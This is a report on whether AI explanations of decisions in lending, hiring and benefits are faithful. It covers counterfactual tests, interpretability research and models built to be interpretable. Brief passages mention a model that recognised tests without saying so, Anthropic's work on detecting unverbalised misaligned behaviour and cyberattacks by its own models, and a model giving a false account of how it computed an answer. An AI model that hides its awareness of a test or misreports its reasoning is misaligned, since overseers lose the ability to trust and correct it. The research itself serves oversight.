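Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models, covering 420 refusals under seven sets of rules for welfare benefits and computer access. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, but not the person's request, could reverse the decision. Among refusals with several reasons, the pass rate ranged from 23% to 70% for the smaller open models and from 92% to 99% for frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The frontier models averaged 84% on refusals with at least four independent reasons.

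An explanation can pass this test without recommending the right change. Arunkumar also asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, and carried out their advice as written. The advice worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not detect the problem. Of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would still have left the person refused after acting on them. Arunkumar used three language models as judges, and they rated 84% to 89% of explanations as largely or fully correct, but these ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When he instead asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, distinguished the two almost perfectly.

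Instructing the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate of each open model that had much room to improve by 14 to 61 percentage points. Calculating the reasons from the rules and giving them to the model worked even better, raising the average pass rate of three smaller models to 95%. An agency that already makes its decisions by fixed rules has no good reason to have a language model infer which ones applied.

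This matters for American lenders, who must give the specific principal reasons for refusing an application. An applicant given two true reasons may assume that fixing those problems is enough, so a lender could technically comply with the rule and still lead her to work on the wrong problem.

### Hiring decisions that don't match their reasons

Employers can at least check whether a model's reasons agree with its decision and with the documents. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did this in *Can AI Judge You?* for four open models that screened artificial résumés for 14 jobs. The researchers had written each résumé to include or omit particular qualifications, so they knew what a correct assessment should contain.

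The researchers compared 2,191 pairs of assessments, one made normally and one after someone had tried to influence the result. In 93 pairs the decision reversed in the direction that person wanted, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem. Sometimes the model changed its reasons to fit the new decision, marking as met a requirement it had marked as unmet, although the résumé was the same. In other cases it rejected a candidate but gave reasons for shortlisting her.

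The 100% rate is not very surprising, because if a correct decision reverses and the evidence stays the same, the reasons must conflict with either the evidence or the decision. The other 2,098 pairs, in which the decision held, are more informative. A new problem appeared in the justification in only 8 of them (0.4%). These figures suggest that decisions and justifications rarely diverge unless something has already changed the decision, although Roy and colleagues write that they "often" do.

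A model's reasons should at least agree with its decision, but Roy and colleagues note that this agreement doesn't show how the model reached the decision. In another of their experiments, four models compared two résumés, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, usually failed to choose it when it came first. An explanation could list the winner's qualifications accurately without mentioning that she was chosen partly because of the order. An employer can find out whether the order mattered only by swapping the résumés and asking again.

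A model can also lower a candidate's score for a weakness without changing its decision. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer could prevent this mismatch by having the model mark each qualification as present or absent, then using a fixed rule to make the decision from those marks. The marks would then be the real reasons for the decision, though they might be wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected missing required qualifications 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%, so someone would still have to compare the marks with the résumé.

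## Can a model's internal workings explain its answer?

An employer can swap two résumés to test whether their order affects a model's choice, but the test doesn't show how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such effects by studying the calculations inside the model. They need its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The employer can record these for an open model such as Llama, but suppliers of closed models usually don't share them.

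### From neurons to features

A model's activations include a list of numbers for each token, which passes through the model's layers. After the attention step in a layer, simple units called neurons process each list separately. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its parameters, adds up the results, and outputs a number that depends on how well the input fits a certain pattern.

Explaining a model by labeling its neurons one by one is difficult because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A model that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't give each concept its own neuron, so it spreads each one over many. Each concept then corresponds to a direction,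 meaning a fixed proportion among the neurons' activations. Researchers call a concept represented this way a feature.

Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and three features. "Texas" has the direction (1, 0), "sonnet" has (0, 1) and "court" has (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both Texas and court, so you can't tell the topic from that neuron alone. Even both neurons together can be ambiguous, because the activations (0.6, 0.8) could mean court at strength 1, or Texas at 0.6 and sonnet at 0.8.

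A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features. It turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and uses those strengths to rebuild the original list as x̂. In its standard form, training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the sum of the squared differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the strengths, which can't be negative, and λ sets how heavily they count. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Each feature's direction has a length of 1, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

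In the example, both readings rebuild (0.6, 0.8) exactly, but the penalty is 1 × λ for court and 1.4 × λ for the combination, so the autoencoder's output is court. If the text was really a sonnet about Texas, that output is wrong. The autoencoder is also designed to allow some error. With λ at 0.1, a strength of 1 for court gives a loss of 0.1, while a strength of 0.95 gives 0.0975, so training leads to a slightly inaccurate copy.

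The autoencoder doesn't name its features. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and choose a label, such as "Texas".

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces these links with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, and its features can also contribute to later layers. Its loss has the same two parts as the autoencoder's, but the penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" whose steps people can label.

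An attribution graph shows these steps for one prompt. Its nodes are mainly active features, and its arrows show their direct effects on each other. Each effect is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

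The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself:

| Change inside Claude | What Claude then answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

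They took the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in these features is the most informative test, because a model that had only memorised "Austin" as the word to follow "Dallas" would probably have kept its answer. Similar swaps worked with other places, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the replacement wasn't a US state.

The tests have weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. The procedure also guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph, so they give the most weight to changes in the final output.

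Models recall some facts through parallel paths rather than a chain of steps. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a smaller model with 18 layers completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. One path ran from "plays" and "sport" and made sports in general more likely, while another ran from Jordan's name and made basketball more likely. Suppressing the features in either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other path.

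A bank could in principle run a similar test on the question about Keller. If the model adds up the votes of the companies she controls, it should represent her control of Birch as an intermediate step. If a tester removed that step, the answer should change to no. If the answer stayed the same, the model's explanation that it had added up the votes would probably be false.

### How much the graphs leave out

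The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those reveal only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the replacement model is a rough copy. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The tests left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text may be better. For each graph, the researchers add what the replacement misses back in as "error nodes", which makes the output match exactly. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the replacement may still reach the same output by a different mechanism.

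The original graphs also leave out how the model's attention patterns are computed. They trace information that moves from one token to another but don't show why the model moved it, which may be what an auditor wants to know when the question is about a long filing.

A feature's absence from a graph is hard to interpret. In only about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude had activated features for a rhyme word before it began the line. In the others, either the transcoder missed the features or Claude had not planned ahead. An auditor who finds no feature for an applicant's race would face the same uncertainty.

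The work is also slow. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the less important parts, typically cutting the nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain. People then label the features and group those with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues found that human labels were generally more reliable than automatic ones, and that no automatic method of grouping was good enough. When Anthropic announced the research in March 2025, it estimated that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, while a bank's file on one customer can run to thousands of words.

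### What makes a model add a citation

*How Do LLMs Cite?*, a June 2026 study from the University of Amsterdam, covers only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model short factual questions, each with one document, and told the model to cite the document only for information that came from it.

Each question ran twice. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the document in one run was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. After its answer, the model could start a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the gap between its scores for these two tokens. They then copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and calculated how much of the difference each one accounted for:

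Score = (gap after copying − gap with irrelevant document) ÷ (gap with relevant document − gap with irrelevant document)

Suppose the gap is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation into the second run raises that run's gap to 1, the score is 3 ÷ 6, so that activation restores half of the difference.

No single part of the model controlled citation. The process seemed to have three stages:

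1. In the first layer, neurons process "Uganda" in the document, and the result affects how the model represents "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both runs, but swapping the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation.
2. In layers 10 to 20, many neurons and attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, add to the effect. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of it. Restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%, which suggests that several conditions have to hold at once.
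3. Later layers combine these signals and raise the score for "[" relative to the full stop.

The researchers then made these components stronger or weaker. Multiplying the outputs of those that favoured citation by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations but slightly reduced accuracy. Across the full set of questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations and slightly more unwanted ones. The change therefore adjusts how readily the model cites, which is useful, but it doesn't make the model rely on the document.

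The same components had some effect on 6,808 harder questions, each with several documents. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right documents on 124 of them (still under 2%), up from 4.

The study concludes that citations rely heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and the question. It also finds that the model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited a document. A model that relies on such cues might cite any filing that mentions Birch, even one that doesn't give Birch's stake in Cedar. The earlier experiment, in which citations followed four planted words, also suggests that citations depend on shallow cues.

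But the design can't distinguish real relevance from a shallow cue, because the relevant document always names the country in the question and a randomly chosen one almost never does. Adding a third document, such as "Uganda borders Kenya", would show whether the name alone is enough. The researchers also suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering, but they acknowledge they didn't map how the model produces its answers. On the harder questions, strengthening the "citation" components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the two processes may overlap more than this account implies.

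### New tools, and an argument about neurons

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps in attribution graphs. A 2025 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, describes a way to extend the graphs to attention. It calls the extension a significant improvement but lists many open questions.

Other tools are meant to make activations quicker to read. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, such as Texas in the earlier example. They present this as preliminary work.

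Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned activations into ordinary sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words, and another copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. The reward was higher when the rebuilt list was closer to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

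These descriptions are useful to an auditor mainly because they can reveal what a model has inferred about a person, such as gender or occupation. A description might reveal that a lender's model has worked out an applicant's gender from her file, but it doesn't show whether the model used her gender in its decision. The training also doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description has to help the second copy rebuild the activations, but it could do so partly through wording that means something different to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm their case studies, and an auditor would have to do the same.

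Since October 2026, some researchers have questioned whether sparse autoencoders and transcoders are necessary. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. He blames the tangled neurons in an early image model mostly on its architecture and on weak tools. He reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, make 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

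In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token through a selection of specialised blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text 95% of the time. Comparing against random text makes this an easy test, and a description could do well even if it left out a neuron's rare roles. For example, one neuron mainly responds to Colorado but also has a rare role involving tornadoes.

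*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would seem incoherent if judged only by what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This may be one reason why editing a fact in a model's parameters can disturb related facts.

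*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is readable, explaining one token from a large model may involve more neurons than anyone can read.

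If the neuron researchers are right, auditors could study the model itself instead of a replacement that may work differently. The dispute is only weeks old, though, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as valuable.

### Can only internal evidence prove that an explanation is faithful?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that it can, because a citation looks the same whether or not the model relied on the source.

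Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit while others estimate the total, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which has the wrong last digit but the right tens digit. But when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. If both methods always give the right total, testing the model on new numbers could not show which one it used.

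The argument does not always hold. Abbas and colleagues' test with altered dates can show where an answer came from without anyone looking inside the model. Internal evidence also relies on evidence from behaviour. The Texas account is convincing largely because replacing Texas with California made Claude answer "Sacramento".

A false account of a model's method does a bank little practical harm if the described method and the real one would always lead to the same decisions about customers. If their decisions would sometimes differ, the right test cases can expose the difference, but those cases are hard to think of. Internal evidence probably helps most here, by suggesting what to test. For example, if a feature for an applicant's neighbourhood is active when a model assesses her loan, the bank has good reason to change her address and run the model again.

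### Taking the evidence to a bank, a court or a customer

Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at Barclays, make the case for using mechanistic interpretability in finance. They argue in *Beyond the black box* that it can locate the parts of a model behind a behaviour. An earlier version, from 2025, included experiments on sentiment analysis, trading, bias and hallucination detection. These showed that researchers can find relevant features in a model and use them to study or change its output. The claim that such tools could help banks satisfy regulators is still a proposal. A regulator would want to know how often the method correctly explains real decisions, and changing a model's output doesn't establish that.

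The EU's Court of Justice also requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible, and a graph with hundreds of nodes is neither. Lindsey and colleagues simplify their graphs into diagrams, but describe these as "subjectively determined". In court, an opposing expert could group the features differently, use a transcoder of another size, or start from neurons. That expert might then present a different account of the same answer, and the judge would have no agreed standard for choosing between the two.

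An expert could present the experiment more easily than the graph. Most judges could understand that replacing Texas with California inside the model changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. For a refused customer, though, a counterfactual about her income is simpler and gives her something she can act on. The expert would also need the exact prompt and model version to recreate the activations, which only the supplier could do for a closed model.

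### What the research teams now prioritise

Two leading teams no longer treat a complete account of a model as their main goal. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term effort to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how those parts interact. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

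Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence on the change was Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its safety tests as tests. Goodfire's researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks, provided they can work directly with neurons.

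Anthropic's new priorities include investigating single incidents, such as cyberattacks by its own models. These investigations often depend on finding out what influenced the model when it acted, and an auditor reviewing a disputed answer needs to know much the same thing. But a laboratory can have specialists with full access to the model study one serious incident, while a bank may have thousands of answers to justify and no access to the model's activations. Some developers are instead trying to build models that are interpretable from the start.

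## What do explainable models give up in capability?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such decisions should use models simple enough to serve as their own explanation, and that these models are often just as accurate as ones people can't understand. Her paper is the best-known objection to the assumption, held by many developers, that understandable models must perform worse.

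She first argues that a post hoc explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

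- 18 to 20 and male,
- 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of this sum:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a fourth rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Extra factors can even reduce accuracy in practice, because people make mistakes when entering them. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

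Rudin also helped forecast failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by 1% at most. But because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Fixing these improved the forecasts significantly.

COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it does not show that three rules can match a large neural network. Rudin's wider claim rests on long experience in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and she makes it mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. She also accepts that interpretable models can take much more computing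 and expertise to build.

Rudin proposed banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues later suggested something similar for banks.

### From tables to open-ended language

Her argument fully applies to the Keller case once someone has extracted the shareholdings, because the control rules then give the exact answer and a neural network could at best match them.

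Rudin's finding about tables is much harder to apply to open-ended language, such as a letter in which a customer explains his wealth. A letter has no columns, so a developer might count words such as "sold" and "inheritance" instead, but "I sold the business" and "I never sold the business" share nearly all their words. Someone has to read the letter to judge whether its dates fit those in the contract, or whether the price is plausible for a company of that size, and a rule engine can't make that judgement either. Rudin's broader suggestion, that developers can build some interpretability into complex models without losing accuracy, is still worth testing on such text.

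Some lenders may also use language models for work that methods based on decision trees do better. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) tested several models on American mortgage applications. They scored the models by F1, which combines two kinds of error into one number, where 1 is the best possible score. GPT-5 scored 0.730 with a prompt written for experts. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.897 after training on past decisions, which was close to the scores of the tree-based methods but still below them.

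GPT-5 is no longer current and was not trained on those lenders' decisions, so newer or specially trained models may do much better. The best tree methods are not interpretable in Rudin's sense either, because they add up the predictions of many trees. Still, a lender that pastes a table of figures into a general chatbot may be giving up both accuracy and explainability.

### Passing every word through named concepts

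A concept-bottleneck model first identifies which concepts from a list are present, then calculates its output from them. This is easiest when the output is one of a few categories. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) found that their text classifiers were competitive with ordinary ones and sometimes better. They also built a version that generates text, which they describe as more challenging.

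Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model of this kind in 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64.

For each position, an ordinary Transformer compares its final list of numbers with a list for each possible output token, w, to get the token's score. Steerling-8B first splits its list into three parts: k comes from 33,732 named concepts, u comes from 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is a residual that holds whatever is left. The score is then:

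ℓ = k·w + u·w + ε·w

At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score. If the model answers "yes" to the question about Keller, with a lead of 0.6 over "no", the concept "company ownership" might account for +0.2 of that lead, "family business" for +0.7, the unnamed concepts for −0.1 and the residual for −0.2. Without "family business", "no" would lead by 0.1. An auditor would therefore have good reason to suspect that the model had not simply added up the votes.

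The design also helps with tests that delete words, because masked tokens appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training. A tester can mask Birch's 22% and measure the effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

Guide Labs got the concept names by having language models tag millions of documents and then merging the tags into a list. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text. People rated how well a sample of the names fitted the words associated with each concept. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

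### How capable is Steerling-8B?

The table compares Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size. "Base" means before training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, average of seven tests | Instruction-tuned, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
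| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of the six others, in line with Madsen and colleagues' summary that it is within roughly 10%. The gap is 26% for the instruction-tuned version, which most customers would use. All these models are far behind the current frontier.

None of the other models is a matched comparison for Steerling-8B. They used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training, their data were different, and their own developers reported most of their scores. Steerling-8B's developers also made avoidable mistakes. They included little mathematics or code in its training text, and for much of the run they masked so many tokens that its general knowledge declined. Further training repaired part of the damage. The gap could therefore overstate or understate how much capability the concepts take away.

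Madsen and colleagues trained matched pairs of much smaller models, with and without the concepts. They conclude that the concepts impose a small handicap that stays fixed as models scale. By their own four measures, the models also became more interpretable as training compute increased. These results are encouraging, but the largest run used less than 1/200 of Steerling-8B's compute, and they compared how well the models predicted text, not benchmark performance. The concept part also made up about 89% of the smallest models, which held them back and probably makes the trend look better than it is.

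The extra parts make up only about 4% of the full-size model's parameters. The main training run took 320 Nvidia A100 processors about 21 days. The training text also had to be labelled, which an ordinary model doesn't require.

### What stays hidden behind the concepts

The three parts always add up to the exact score, even if the concepts explain nothing, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The important measure is therefore the size of each part. In the instruction-tuned version, the concepts account for 89% of the score, measured by size. But that figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the share that an auditor can read could be much lower.

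To close one gap in the explanations, Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and they kept the residual. This small experiment is the clearest evidence in the paper that making explanations more complete reduces capability.

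A label can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A lender might see that "sports" had lowered an applicant's chances and not realise that her sex was the reason. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) similarly warns that a list with missing or poorly defined concepts can produce incomplete or skewed explanations.

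The layers before the concepts remain as opaque as in any other Transformer. An auditor can see that "company ownership" contributed to the answer, but not how the model decided that this concept was present. Most of the concepts describe topics. The Keller case depends on whether one adds 30% and 22% or multiplies the shares along the chain, and a list of topics can't show which the model did.

### Cutting most of the connections

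Weight-sparse transformers make the calculation itself easier to follow. Most of their parameters are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest parameters in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

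One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, but it did much worse when they froze only the circuits.

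Understanding a circuit can reveal a fault in advance. One circuit studied by Gao and colleagues judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This kind of warning would be useful to a bank that uses a model to assess customers.

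When sparse and ordinary models were matched on how well they predict training text, rather than on benchmark scores, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across 20 simple tasks. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability, so the sparse equivalent of an ordinary model that costs $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

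Even these models remain mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero parameter at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the parameter matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test the rule, they put the parameter back only where the rule applied. If removing the parameter had raised the loss by 0.010 and putting it back in those places brought the loss to within 0.002 of its original value, the rule recovered 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, putting the parameter back everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

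Short rules describing when a parameter matters passed reliably on fresh text for 15.0% of the parameters sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% of those from a second. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparsity helps, but even in the best case about 85% of the nonzero parameters had no short rule that passed. Some of those parameters have almost no effect, so they may not matter. The rules also don't show what a parameter contributes.

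### Training models to write reasoning that others can check

A developer can train a model to write clearer reasoning without changing its design. In 2024, OpenAI measured the resulting loss in capability on school mathematics problems, using what it called prover-verifier games. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to judge them. The prover sometimes had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier and sometimes convincing wrong ones, which taught the verifier what to look for.

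When OpenAI rewarded the prover model only for right answers, its accuracy rose the most, but its solutions became hard to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. Training for checkable solutions raised accuracy only about half as much. For example, if rewarding only right answers would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, training for checkable solutions would raise it to about 70%.

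The less accurate model could still be the better choice for a bank. With those figures, the checkable model makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and the more accurate model makes 200. Suppose, using invented detection rates, that reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the checkable model's clear solutions but only 40% of those in the other model's obscure ones. They would then miss 90 errors from the checkable model and 120 from the more accurate one. OpenAI's test covered only school mathematics and used models that are now old.

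A newer result seems to show no loss of capability. Cheng and colleagues trained their mortgage model to write its reasoning, then an explanation, then its decision, and rewarded it when the decision was right. Its F1 score rose from 0.723 to 0.897, and loan professionals preferred its explanations to those of the untrained model. A separate set of parameters adjusted the tone for consumers, and the F1 score with the consumer prompt was 0.893.

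The model was also learning from thousands of past decisions, so the improvement doesn't show that explaining helped. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained the same way but without the explanations. The reward depended only on the decision, so a model that gave false reasons would still earn it in full whenever its decision was correct.

### When explanations improve accuracy

Explanations can also help as part of the input. Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) added an explanation to each example and tested four models on six benchmarks. Accuracy often rose on classification tasks, but the results for mathematics depended on the model and the source of the explanations. Explanations written by another language model were competitive with those written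 by people.

Choosing prompt examples in which the model's explanation of its own answer scored highest for faithfulness raised accuracy only slightly on average and sometimes lowered it. Two measures of faithfulness often selected different examples. Swapping explanations between unrelated examples removed only part of the benefit, so some of it may come from the explanations' format. The results from Dhaini and colleagues give developers a reason to include explanations in prompts, but the more accurate answers are no easier to audit.

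The New York grid forecasts are better evidence that explainability itself can help. If a bank's rule engine kept identifying the wrong owner because of one bad register entry, explainability could help the bank in the same way, by letting staff trace the error to that entry.

### Copying a black box into a small model that explains itself

Distillation trains a small model to imitate another model. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, used it to combine a statistical black box and its explanations in one program for schools. A conventional method first splits each of the black box's estimates into parts. A student's estimated chance of going to college might be:

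0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01

The average for all students is 0.23. Strong results in mathematics add 0.09, low family income subtracts 0.02, and the last 0.01 is unexplained. SHAP would have shared that remainder among the factors, but here it has to appear in the explanation. A large language model turns the figures into sentences. A version of Google's Gemma 4 with about two billion parameters is then trained to produce the estimate, the explanation and a recommendation from the student's details alone.

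In simulations with a perfectly accurate original, the small model's estimates had a correlation of more than 0.90 with the truth. A correlation of 0.90 leaves 19% of the variation unexplained, so Pan and colleagues are generous in calling this nearly lossless. With a realistic original, almost all the remaining error came from the original. The small model repeated that error in confident prose, and how well it wrote gave no clue to how accurate its estimates were. When one recommendation was right for nearly everyone, the small model tended to give it to everyone.

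They then used data from a national survey of American high-school students to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses raise college enrolment. An audit compared each explanation with the figures it was supposed to describe. 98.8% of the explanations passed, and the audit found no invented numbers. The model runs on an ordinary laptop with about 4 gigabytes of memory, so a school doesn't have to send student records to a supplier.

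A bank could try this with a model that predicts loan defaults. At the same pass rate, about 12 explanations in 1,000 would need correcting. But the audit checks whether the explanation matches the breakdown of the original model's estimate, so any fault in that breakdown carries over into the explanation. The method also starts from a table of known factors, and nothing in the study suggests it would work for judging a letter about a customer's wealth.

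### What each method costs

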